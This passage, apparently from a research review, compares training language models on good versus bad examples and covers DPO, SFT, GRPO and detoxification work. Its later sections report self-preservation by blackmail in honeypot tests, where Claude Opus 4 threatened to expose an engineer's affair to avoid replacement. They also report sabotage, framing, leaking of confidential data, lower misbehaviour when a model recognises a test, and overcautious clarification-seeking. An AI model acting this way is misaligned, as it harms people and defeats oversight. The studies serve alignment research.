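| After one step against the myth instead | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The developer correctly marked "forever" as false, but training against it made the model much more likely to repeat the myth. "Forever" started with a probability of only 0.01, so nearly all of the probability the myth gained came from the truth and the vague remark. Training against the myth itself works well, because the myth started with a high probability and the truth was the next most likely answer.

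The unlikelihood term would have done almost nothing here, since its push is proportional to the unwanted answer's probability. DPO trains on log-probabilities, so its push on a rejected token stays near full strength however rare the token is. The factor $1-a$ weakens this push as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it falls only from 0.50 to 0.33 when the ratio of their probabilities has grown a thousandfold.

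In a real pair, training also raises the probability of the chosen answer, so the damage depends on the combined effect of raising one answer and lowering the other. Ren and Sutherland measured this effect in their small language models. During DPO, every answer they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones. They also summed the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answers. This total rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, faster than SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen answers themselves. They suggest that this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens may also explain why models sometimes repeat the same phrase after preference training.

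### Limiting the pull of rejected answers

Ren and Sutherland's counterintuitive remedy was to run SFT on both the chosen and rejected answers, so that the rejected ones were no longer rare, and then run DPO as usual. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one trained only on chosen answers. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers 69% of the time and Claude 60%. The method suits ordinary preference data, where many rejected answers are decent. But few developers would want to teach a model to write nerve agent recipes, even if doing so made it safer to train against them later.

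Cho and colleagues change the loss. In place of the rejected answer's current probability, they use a mixture of that probability and the reference model's:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y^- \mid x) = \lambda\, \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$$

The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)$, however rare the rejected answer becomes. In the example above, with $\lambda = 0.5$, lowering the chosen answer's probability to 0.2 and the rejected answer's to 0.01 now raises the loss slightly above its starting value, while raising the chosen answer's probability to 0.8 still lowers the loss. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the chosen answer's probability never falls below $1-\lambda$ times its original value as long as the loss decreases at every step.

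For models that process images as well as text, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, reduce the weight of rejected answers that are already unlikely. They multiply the rejected answer's term by:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is a threshold, and $\tau$ sets how gradually the weight falls. With a threshold of −3 and $\tau = 1$, a rejected answer averaging −2 keeps 73% of its weight and one averaging −6 keeps 5%. The method scored 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of how well captions match human ones, against 136.9 for ordinary DPO.

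### Prohibitions instead of preferences

These repairs all reduce the influence of bad answers, but Quan Cheng's *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues for relying on bad answers more. Cheng observes that which of two answers is better depends on who is asking, what they know and how they will use the answer. Accuracy, tone, length and many other qualities also affect one another, so no finite set of comparisons can capture them. A model trained on comparisons instead learns features that merely accompany good answers, such as agreement with the user. Annotators sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, so some preference pairs reward the wrong answer.

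Cheng argues that prohibitions are separate and checkable. An answer either contradicts itself or doesn't, and a false statement is false in every context. Each new prohibition rules out some answers without allowing any old ones back, until nearly everything left is acceptable. Cheng compares this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a universal claim that no number of confirming cases could prove. As evidence, Cheng cites a method that performs as well as standard reinforcement learning on maths problems by penalising wrong reasoning without rewarding correct reasoning. Cheng presents no new experiments and accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive training.

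Zhang and colleagues had already described the main difficulty: developers would have to penalise "a vast space of undesirable responses". Even if the number of prohibitions is finite, infinitely many answers can break them. Applying even the single rule "state nothing false" requires a judge who knows the truth about every subject. Ruling out the claim that swallowed gum takes seven years to pass through the body still leaves six years, eight years and forever. A single demonstration that gum passes through within days contradicts all of these answers, so for facts, Popper's asymmetry can favour good examples.

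The maths result also depends on what the model would answer instead. Removing wrong answers helps when the model's next choice is likely to be right, as it may be when the model can nearly solve the problem. If the next choice is a myth, removing other errors makes the model more likely to repeat the myth.

Prohibitions needn't involve training on bad answers, either. Cheng's example is Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. A developer could fine-tune on the revised answers as good examples without training against the originals.

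### The model's own mistakes

In Gold's setting, a learner gains nothing by asking about a string, because the teacher will eventually label every string. With a finite training set, the choice of which answers to label matters a great deal. Goldberg's learner proposes the answers, so the teacher corrects mistakes the learner actually makes.

In many preference datasets, people or other models wrote both answers, and the model in training might never produce either. Ren and Sutherland argue that this makes the squeezing effect worse, because the model probably gives the rejected answer a low probability already. Answers sampled from the model itself, called on-policy data, tend to have much higher probabilities, so training against them is more like the last row of the table above than the two rows before it. On-policy negative examples therefore target errors that need correcting and do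 less damage to everything else.

However, sampling is a poor way to find answers that the model almost never writes. If an answer has a probability of 0.01%, a developer would need about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. When such answers are dangerous, someone has to find prompts that make them more common.

The same problem affects good answers. Goldberg notes that a model may never say "I don't know" on its own, which leaves nothing for feedback to reward. Goldberg proposes teaching the phrase with demonstrations first, then using reinforcement learning to teach the model when to say it, with high scores for correct answers, lower ones for abstaining and strongly negative ones for errors. Suppose the scores are 1, 0 and −3. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p - 3(1-p)$, which is higher than the score for abstaining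 only if $p$ is more than 0.75. The penalty for an error thus sets how sure the model should be before it answers.

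## Experiments that compare good examples alone with good and bad together

A clean test of negative examples would train two copies of a model on the same prompts and good answers, and give bad answers to only one of them. In several experiments that come close to this, adding bad answers more than tripled the gain from training, made almost no difference, or left the model worse than before, depending on the task and method.

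### Wrong answers to science questions

The largest effect comes from a multiple-choice test in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025). Hamdan and Yuret fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open base model, on 6,615 school science questions from the ARC benchmark, each paired with its correct answer. One question asks which of sodium, chlorine, table salt and salt water is a compound (table salt). To test a model, they took the option with the highest log-probability per character as its choice. Accuracy on 1,172 new questions rose from 60% to 66%.

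They then trained a second copy of the base model on the same questions with wrong answers, as if those answers were right. The contrast came only at test time, when they scored each option $a$ for a question $q$ by:

$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \log p_{+}(a \mid q) - \log p_{-}(a \mid q)$$

Here $p_{+}$ is the probability under the copy that learned correct answers and $p_{-}$ is the probability under the copy that learned wrong ones. Accuracy rose to 81%. Going from 64 to 128 wrong answers added nearly 15 points, while each doubling of the correct answers added less than one point on average. The correct answers were hardly necessary, since using the original base model for $p_{+}$ gave a similar learning curve.

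Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the model must already have had the knowledge, hidden behind other plausible answers. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that subtraction removes a bias toward common wording. An option's log-probability depends on how common its wording is as well as on whether it is correct, so "salt water" might beat "table salt" merely because it is the more common phrase. Both copies share this bias, so subtracting one copy's log-probability from the other's cancels it.

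One of their own experiments supports this explanation. They replaced the wrong answers with text from an unrelated test, so that the second copy learned to answer the question about compounds with "is playing the piano". Such answers contain nothing about plausible mistakes in science, yet accuracy still reached 70%. A model trained on them probably learns to ignore the question, so $p_{-}(a \mid q)$ approaches $p(a)$, the option's probability without any question. The score then becomes:

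$$\log \frac{p_{+}(a \mid q)}{p(a)}$$

This measures how much the question raises the option's probability, and a developer could estimate it without any wrong answers.

It can't explain the whole gain, because plausible wrong answers helped most. On new questions, the copy trained on them made correct answers less likely and wrong ones more likely, although it had never trained on a correct answer, so it must have been able to tell them apart. On ARC, this suggests real knowledge of science. The method also raised Mistral's accuracy from 83% to 96% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, but that result is harder to interpret. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so the second copy may only have learned to recognise machine-written text.

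The method only ranks the options it is given, and Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that it can't easily generate text. Suppose gibberish has a log-probability of −50 under the first copy and −60 under the second. Its score is 10, while a correct answer with log-probabilities of −4 and −6 scores only 2. The jump to 81% therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would gain as much from training on wrong answers.

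They also took a measurement that doesn't depend on the subtraction. While training the first copy on correct answers, they tracked how likely it was to give several kinds of answer to new questions. Correct answers became more likely and irrelevant text less likely, but the probability of the most plausible wrong answer barely fell. Training on correct answers taught the model what an answer to a science question looks like, but did much less to teach it to tell the correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

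### When the chosen answer is only the better one

Preference data allow a more direct comparison, because a developer can train on the chosen answers and leave out the rejected ones. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, using UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs and two models that had already gone through SFT on other data. GPT-4.1 then judged the trained models' answers against GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The table shows each model's win rate, corrected for answer length.

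| Training on UltraFeedback | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.73% | 2.39% |
| SFT on chosen answers | 0.27% | 2.86% |
| SFT on chosen and rejected answers | 0.19% | 2.18% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 5.14% |

Pang and colleagues caution that UltraFeedback's chosen answers suit preference training better than SFT, so LLaMA's drop to 0.27% may not mean that good examples are harmful. A language model rated the answers, and a chosen answer only had to score higher than the other answer in its pair. In about half of the pairs, the scores differed by less than one point. A mediocre answer can be useful in a preference pair if the other answer is worse, but it makes a poor demonstration.

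The amount of SFT also mattered. Pang and colleagues got their best result for LLaMA, 14.42%, by running DPO on the clearer pairs and then SFT on the chosen answers from the 7,387 closest pairs. When they moved 30,653 pairs from DPO to SFT, the score fell to 3.80%. Adding an SFT loss to DPO throughout training, the usual remedy for falling probabilities, gave only 4.25%.

AlpacaEval measures which answer a judge prefers, so it provides little evidence about false beliefs. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, DPO raised LLaMA's score from 45 to 53 and Mistral's from 43 to 53. Pang and colleagues give no TruthfulQA score for SFT on the chosen answers alone, so the gain may not have required the rejected answers.

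In another experiment, adding answers that real users had complained about made almost no difference. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, used a language model to search a million conversations for reactions such as "thank you" or "that's wrong". They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 8,448 answers that users had approved of, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to the base model's in 78% of comparisons. They then trained it further with KTO, using both approved answers and ones that users had complained about, and this raised the figure to 79%.

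But the same number of randomly chosen chat answers had already achieved 75%. The test mostly measured whether a base model had learned to hold a conversation, so either kind of feedback could make little difference. The labels were also noisy. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked a sample by hand, only 58 of the 134 pieces of feedback that the search found were correct.

### Code completion

Good examples did much better in a study of code completion, where a model fills a gap in a program. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop small models from inventing methods, parameters, variables and imports. They used real lines of code as the good answers and had three of OpenAI's GPT-5 models write plausible wrong versions, for example with a call to a method that doesn't exist. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder on about 100,000 such pairs.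 The table shows how often the model reproduced the real code exactly on Delulu, their benchmark for this kind of error.

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 42.9% |
| SFT on the real code | 58.7% | 61.7% |
| ORPO on the pairs | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| DPO on the pairs | 13.3% | 24.2% |

ORPO adds a penalty on rejected answers to the SFT loss, so comparing it with SFT nearly isolates the effect of including bad examples. Including the rejected answers added 1.0 point for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger one.

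Erfanian and colleagues give two reasons why SFT did so well and DPO so badly. The first is that the wrong versions were neither too obvious nor too subtle, so a training set selected using them already contained most of the information that a preference method would add. This fits the main experiment poorly. The researchers had a panel of AI judges that could select examples by difficulty, but they didn't use it there. SFT used only the real code, so the wrong versions can have had little influence on what the model learned.

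They did test selection by difficulty separately, with 5,000 examples at a time. The 7B model scored 32.7% after training on examples whose wrong versions fooled few judges, and 37.7% after training on those that fooled nearly all. But it scored only 18.7% after training on 5,000 random examples from the same pool. A random sample contains both easy and hard examples, so its score should have fallen between the other two. Runs of this size evidently vary for reasons other than difficulty, so difficulty may not explain the five-point gap between the first two scores.

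Their second reason is that code completion depends on stopping in the right place. SFT trains the model to end exactly where the real code ends, while DPO can reward any text that differs from the rejected version, including text that runs on too long. The DPO models did run on, but when the researchers cut each completion to the correct number of lines, the 7B model's score rose only from 24.2% to 25.8%. This can't remove extra text at the end of a line, but overrunning still seems unlikely to explain most of the collapse.

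The similarity of the two answers may be a better explanation. A wrong version often differed from the real code by a single name. Pang and colleagues suggest that such similar pairs make DPO unstable and can lower the probability of both answers. ORPO's SFT term works against this by continuing to raise the probability of the real code. Measuring the probabilities during training would show whether this explanation is right.

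SFT also needed a lot of data. With 5,000 or 20,000 randomly chosen examples, the 7B model did worse than before training, and it reached its full score only with 50,000. The comparison with ORPO used the full 100,000, so negative examples might still help when good ones are scarce.

### The model's own right and wrong answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes both the good and the bad answers during training. The usual method for questions with checkable answers is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers a prompt several times, and a checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. Training then weights each answer by:

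$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

If one of five answers is right, the mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the right answer gets a weight of 2 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. Rejection sampling uses the same checker but trains only on the right answers.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, compared both methods with ordinary SFT and DPO for recalling facts. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short questions without reasoning first, and removed test questions about any fact in the training set. SFT used the datasets' reference answers. DPO paired each reference answer with the model's own most frequent wrong answer in 16 attempts. The table averages their accuracy figures over the three models.

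| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 24.8% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| SFT on reference answers | 57.3% | 26.2% | 25.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 59.5% | 29.7% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| DPO | 57.5% | 25.5% | 21.2% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.2% | 39.1% | 27.1% | 4.3% |

DPO's result counts against the view that a model mainly needs examples of what is wrong. Its rejected answers were the model's own most common mistakes, which seem the best ones to train against, yet it gained less than two points on every test. Training a model once against a particular answer to a particular question apparently does little to improve its answers to other questions.

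Reinforcement learning did far better, but mostly by bringing out facts that the models already had. Given 256 attempts at each question, the original models could usually find the same answers. For some test questions in Natural Questions, the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of 128 attempts before training but wasn't the model's first choice. After training, it was the first choice for about 52% of these questions. No method helped on SimpleQA, where the models rarely produced a right answer before training.

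On PopQA, SFT on reference answers achieved about 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and for Qwen the two methods scored nearly the same, at 22.1% and 22.3%. PopQA's questions follow a few templates, such as asking for a person's occupation, so demonstrations may have taught the models what kind of answer each template needs.

The comparison between reinforcement learning (GRPO) and SFT on the model's own correct answers (rejection sampling) is the most informative about negative examples. On Natural Questions, the difference was more than nine points. But the methods don't differ only in their use of wrong answers. GRPO gives a right answer a weight of 2 if it was the only right answer out of five, and 0.5 if four of the five were right, so it concentrates on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Rejection sampling gave every right answer the same weight. GRPO also trains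 on answers from the latest version of the model at every step, while Yang and colleagues collected new answers for rejection sampling only between rounds.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested how much fresh answers matter, using counting puzzles and the small base model Qwen3-4B. SFT on correct answers written by the original model scored 66.9%, about the same as no training (67.3%). Collecting new answers from the updated model for each of three rounds raised the SFT score to 70.1%, while GRPO reached 77.8% on the same prompts. Chaudhry tuned the settings for SFT but used a standard recipe for GRPO. Fresher answers therefore closed about 30% of the gap between SFT and GRPO. The rest could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, the extra weight it gives rare successes, or its collecting new answers 300 times.

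Most of GRPO's gain on the harder prompt sets came from hard puzzles, on which SFT barely improved the model. SFT used the model's own correct answers, which mostly demonstrate what it can already do. When Chaudhry used a mix of easy, medium and hard prompts, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers available for SFT were to hard ones.

*Aletheia* (2026) provides some evidence that the wrong answers themselves matter. It compares ways of training models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to judge code. At every size, a method with wrong answers and only partly fresh data beat one with fresh data and no wrong answers. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise got better results in mathematics by training on all of a model's answers, weighted by reward, than on its correct answers alone. They had to change the loss because the model collapses if the loss on a wrong answer is simply multiplied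 by a negative reward. Training can then lower the total loss without limit by pushing that answer's probability towards zero.

### Turning mistakes into good examples

A developer can also use a bad answer to write a good one. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, tried this with LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. For most of the data, GPT-4 compared the model's description of an image with a reference description and wrote new questions and answers about the errors it found. For pictures of books, the researchers built the questions directly. If the model had mistaken a travel book for a recipe book, one question asked whether it was a travel book (yes) and another whether it was a recipe book (no). They then used ordinary SFT to train the model on the new questions and answers along with the reference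 descriptions.

The researchers compared this with SFT on the reference descriptions alone and with three versions of DPO, using 10,000 images from each of three datasets. The table shows the total improvement on three tests of whether the model describes things that aren't in the image.

| Training | OCRVQA | TextCaps | LLaVA-150k |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference descriptions | −1.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
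| DPO, range of three versions | 0.6 to 8.7 | 3.9 to 7.8 | 1.3 to 9.6 |
| SFT with corrections | 8.9 | 9.9 | 11.8 |

SFT with corrections did best on all three datasets, even though it didn't directly train the model against any answer. Training on the corrections alone, without the reference descriptions, made little difference. But the corrections had to be specific. Most of the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 had no list of common visual errors to guide it.

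The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other methods, because the corrected training sets had more text and drew on GPT-4's knowledge. When Zhu and colleagues averaged the ten least accurate answers on each dataset, a version of DPO scored higher than training with corrections every time. On TextCaps, the average was 0.7 out of 10 with corrections, and 1.1 and 1.7 with two versions of DPO. For harmful content, a few terrible answers can matter more than the average, and the researchers say it is unclear how well their method would work against toxic text.

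### What seems to decide the outcome

The source of the good answers explains some of the disagreement. Unlike a line of code from a working project, the better of two machine-written answers may not be a reliable target. The model's own correct answers are safe but change it little, because SFT has the most effect on answers to which the model assigns low probability. Reference answers from elsewhere change the model more, but in Yang and colleagues' experiment the models mostly memorised them. Fu and colleagues' method partly avoids both problems by changing only the wrong words in the model's own response.

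It also matters whether the examples target the model's own errors. Zhu and colleagues' corrections did, and they worked much better than additional reference descriptions of the same images. But finding those errors required GPT-4 and a reference to compare against. Rejection sampling similarly needs a checker to identify wrong answers and discard them. In both cases, someone or something has already marked answers as bad, and that information reaches the model through the choice of good examples.

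Training can therefore use only good examples even when the process that produced them also used bad ones. Developers who say that good examples were enough may have relied heavily on knowledge of bad ones. Both approaches also depend on developers noticing errors, because a developer who hasn't noticed an error can write a correction for it or mark it as wrong only by luck.

The last condition is whether the model has to rank answers or write them. Suppose one model gives the truth a probability of 0.02 and the myth 0.01, and another gives the truth 0.40 and the myth 0.50. Only the first model ranks the truth above the myth, but it almost never states the truth, while the second does so 40% of the time. Hamdan and Yuret's score and the DPO loss both depend on the gap between answers, which is all that a multiple-choice test measures. SFT raises the probability of the good answer itself,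 which has to be high for the model to write that answer often. A chatbot has to write its answers, so negative examples are most likely to help it when combined with training that keeps good answers probable, as in ORPO and reinforcement learning.

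## How far curated examples reduce toxic and harmful behaviour

No list of correct answers can cover behaviour such as insults or blackmail, so a good example of conduct has to show a way of behaving that the model can apply to situations the examples don't include. The first experiments of this kind tried only to make models less offensive, and they partly succeeded.

### Early work on toxic language

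Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence openings from the web for *RealToxicityPrompts* and had GPT-2 continue each one 25 times. An automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the harmless ones. After further training on non-toxic web pages, it still did so for 59% of the toxic openings and 23% of the harmless ones.

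These figures depend on the number of attempts. If every toxic opening carried the same risk, a fall from 88% to 59% over 25 attempts would mean that the risk per attempt fell from about 8% to 3.5%. Training on good text would then have prevented more than half of the toxic output, but repeated attempts would still produce some.

Park and Rudzicz (2022), in *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus*, used 1,225 especially difficult openings from the same collection. Training GPT-2 on the least toxic 5% of a sample of web pages cut its toxic continuations from 38.9% to 11.2%. They then trained another copy on the most toxic 2% and used it as a contrast, much as Hamdan and Yuret used a copy trained on wrong answers. While the detoxified model wrote, they lowered the probability of any word that the toxic copy favoured more strongly than it did. This cut the rate further, to 5.75%. When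 they applied the same contrast to the original GPT-2, with no training on good text, the rate fell only to 32.0%, which suggests that most of the reduction came from the good text.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, found that detoxification has harmful side effects. They filtered training data and outputs instead of fine-tuning on good examples, but selecting good examples with a classifier could cause the same problems. The model trained with their strictest filter predicted text about as well as one a third of its size. Prediction got worse for all kinds of text, but most of all for text about marginalised groups and for tweets in African-American English. The classifier also became a less reliable measure of toxicity, and after strong detoxification human raters disagreed with most of its confident toxicity labels. The word "gay" appeared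 in 30.2% of the continuations it flagged from the most strictly filtered model.

In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) of OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a much smaller set of examples: 80 questions with carefully written answers. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history and technology, and ten targeted subjects that the model had handled badly. One of the ten asked what makes a person beautiful, and the answer explained that standards differ between people and cultures. Evaluators who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated the fine-tuned models' answers closer to the intended values, and the largest model improved the most. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart in the training set.

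As a control, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, which were well written but took no particular stance. These copies scored between the original and the values-trained models on toxicity, so good prose helped somewhat and the content of the answers helped more. Some biases changed instead of disappearing. The words the models most often used to describe women went from "Mom" and a slur to "Independent" and "Tomboy". Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the 80 answers worked by drawing on pretraining text with similar attitudes, which would make this a case of elicitation.

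### The blackmail test

In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues published the closest test of good examples at a frontier laboratory. They studied how Claude acts when it can use tools such as email.

In the best-known scenario, the model reads a company's emails and learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's own report on Claude Opus 4, which says the model often threatened to reveal the affair. In one version of the scenario, it did so up to 96% of the time. Other developers' models sometimes did the same. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the original 2025 study, stresses that everyone in these scenarios is fictional and that Anthropic had seen no such conduct in real use. Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test, so a low score may partly reflect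 the model recognising the test.

A scenario that tempts a model in this way is called a honeypot. Kutasov and colleagues used three, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate in their main experiments is the average over all three.

They considered several explanations for the behaviour. Anthropic's training after pretraining might have rewarded it by accident, or training for other abilities might have generalised badly. Or the safety training might have had a gap. At the time, nearly all of it was chats in which Claude had no tools, so in an unfamiliar situation the model might have fallen back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs.

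Kutasov and colleagues favour the last explanation. When they ran a scaled-down version of the alignment training on a smaller model, its misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off early. The rate should have risen if that training encouraged blackmail. In the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when they gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Some of its good conduct may have been tied to the character "Claude", so that it followed the usual plot more often when playing another AI.

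For their third piece of evidence, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that behave well, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model fine-tuned only on the chats, even though the stories weren't about blackmail or the other honeypots.

This is good evidence that the safety training had a gap, but weaker evidence that science fiction filled it, because better stories can improve a model's conduct even if bad stories didn't cause the problem. The scaled-down run also used mostly alignment data, so it hardly tests whether training for other abilities contributed. Tice and colleagues tested the role of stories more directly by changing the AI stories in the pretraining data.

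### Good conduct with and without reasons

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, in which an AI with a strong goal has an unethical way to reach it. They sampled the model's responses and used a language model to discard every transcript in which the AI chose the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens, lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the company's preference model, which scores answers for reinforcement learning, worked even less well. They think this was because the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging conduct in such situations.

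Next they changed how Claude wrote the responses by adding instructions to its system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instructions before training, so the data contained only the scenarios and responses. They again used the judge to keep only responses that showed good conduct. Training on these responses lowered the misalignment rate to about 3%, and to about 1% when they increased the data to 85 million tokens.

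The two kinds of transcript differ mainly in how the AI explains itself. In a transcript written without the added instructions, an AI that inspects fishing boats could sabotage a rival system whose hasty inspections have led to accidents. It considers at length how sabotage would affect its goals, then declines in a sentence or two. In a transcript written with the instructions, an AI has the chance to alter performance data. It works through its obligations, calls the alteration falsification, and plans to challenge an unfair comparison through proper channels.

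Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. A model that sees only the action can learn "don't sabotage the rival system", while one that also sees the reasons can apply them elsewhere. (The reasons were part of the visible response, since the training data contained no private reasoning.)

Some of the difference may come from how likely the model already was to write each set of responses. SFT changes a model little when the demonstrated answer is already likely. The filtered transcripts were the model's own responses, and Claude Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of the test runs. SFT on a model's own correct answers also did little to improve performance on Chaudhry's counting puzzles. The added instructions led to responses that the model was less likely to write unaided, so training on them would change it more, whether or not they contained reasons.

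Another of their results fits this explanation. When they trained the model on well-behaved responses preceded by a prompt telling it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals, the misalignment rate fell by more. Such a prompt makes bad actions more likely, and SFT lowers the probability of likely alternatives the most. Separating the two explanations would require training a model on good responses that it rarely writes and that give no reasons.

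Filtering can also fail to remove the harmful effect of training data. Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an AI agent using tools. Some contained harmful steps, such as slowing down another program to free up computing power. After training on these records, Llama 3.3 70B leaked confidential information in 24.9% of runs of one honeypot test, up from 4.6%. Deleting every harmful step before training barely lowered the rate, to 24.6%. Training on records that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start still raised the rate from 4.6% to 15.5%.

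The extra leaking evidently did not come only from the harmful steps. This was a harsher case than Anthropic's, where the judge discarded whole transcripts and nobody had asked the model to misbehave. Dixit also tested only one model on one version of the prompt. But the result shows that a model can learn to behave badly from a dataset that contains no bad actions.

### Advice to people in a dilemma

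Training on examples that imitate the test makes the test less informative, so Kutasov and colleagues also wrote a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

In one example, a security specialist at a power grid asks about a rule that requires human approval before any automated defence affects more than 10% of the network. Attackers have been exploiting the delay, and the specialist is considering raising the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to choose a number and says the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It asks what went wrong in an earlier incident, when an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

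This advice set matched the imitation honeypots with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The model trained on the advice set also did best on a separate automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, whose situations were less like the training data.

The answers went through several rounds of work. Claude started from a section of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. It generated a scenario, drafted the user's message and revised it. It then wrote an answer with added instructions. Finally, it reviewed the answer against the constitution and rewrote it. Kutasov and colleagues tested the process by leaving out one step at a time:

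| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Honeypots, the model's own good responses | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses written with the best added instructions | about 3% |
| The same, with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, full process | about 1% |
| Advice, without revising the user's message | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of the answer | 19% |

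Without the final rewriting, the advice set was almost useless, even though its answers came from a prompt that encouraged the model to follow the constitution. The same kind of prompt had been enough to make the honeypot data work. Answer quality may matter more when the training situations are very different from the test, since the model can then carry over only the general approach.

### Good examples made with knowledge of bad ones

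Every dataset in the table trained the model only on good behaviour, yet the filtered honeypots largely failed and the full advice set largely worked. The later experiments show that the content of the good examples was the problem. If Anthropic had stopped after the first 10,000 transcripts, the result would have looked like strong evidence that a model must also be shown what is wrong.

But judgments about bad behaviour went into the data at nearly every stage. The advice set began with a summary of the conduct that worried the researchers. The judge for the honeypot data had to recognise bad actions to discard them. The final rewriting step, on which the advice set depended, found and corrected weaknesses in the answers. Training then used the corrected answers without marking the drafts as worse.

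Claude Sonnet 4 had also been through preference training before these experiments, so the results don't show what good examples would do for a model that had never received negative feedback. Anthropic's released models go through reinforcement learning as well. Kutasov and colleagues write that they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with similar effects, and that they chose SFT for most experiments because it is faster to work with.

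They didn't test whether adding bad answers to the loss would have helped further, but Google DeepMind did. Its *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar advice set for Gemini 3 Flash. SFT on this set improved the model on all four tests of unfamiliar situations. In one, the model acts as a therapist while a simulated client presses it to confirm delusions. In another, an auditing model spends five turns trying to make it abandon a particular trait.

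The team then paired each good answer with one written without any description of the desired trait. Ordinary DPO mostly made the rejected answers extremely unlikely without making the good answers more likely, so they switched to a method from Cho and colleagues that limits this effect. The results were only sometimes slightly better than SFT's, and training was harder to keep stable. Google DeepMind concluded that the method wasn't worth using over SFT. The rejected answers were ordinary replies, not dangerous ones, so the model may have had little to learn from them beyond what the good answers already showed.

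The team also found that sensible examples can cause problems when many of them share a pattern. To teach the model to ask for clarification when a request is unclear, they wrote many examples in which it did so. The model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". The researchers built a tool that searches a dataset for such repeated patterns, and they mixed their examples with ordinary chat data. Without the ordinary data, the model sometimes became worse at using tools.

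### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice set worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they tried teaching the constitution itself. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which Slocum and colleagues used to implant false beliefs. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts, papers and other texts about the constitution, then trained a base model on these texts before training it to chat.

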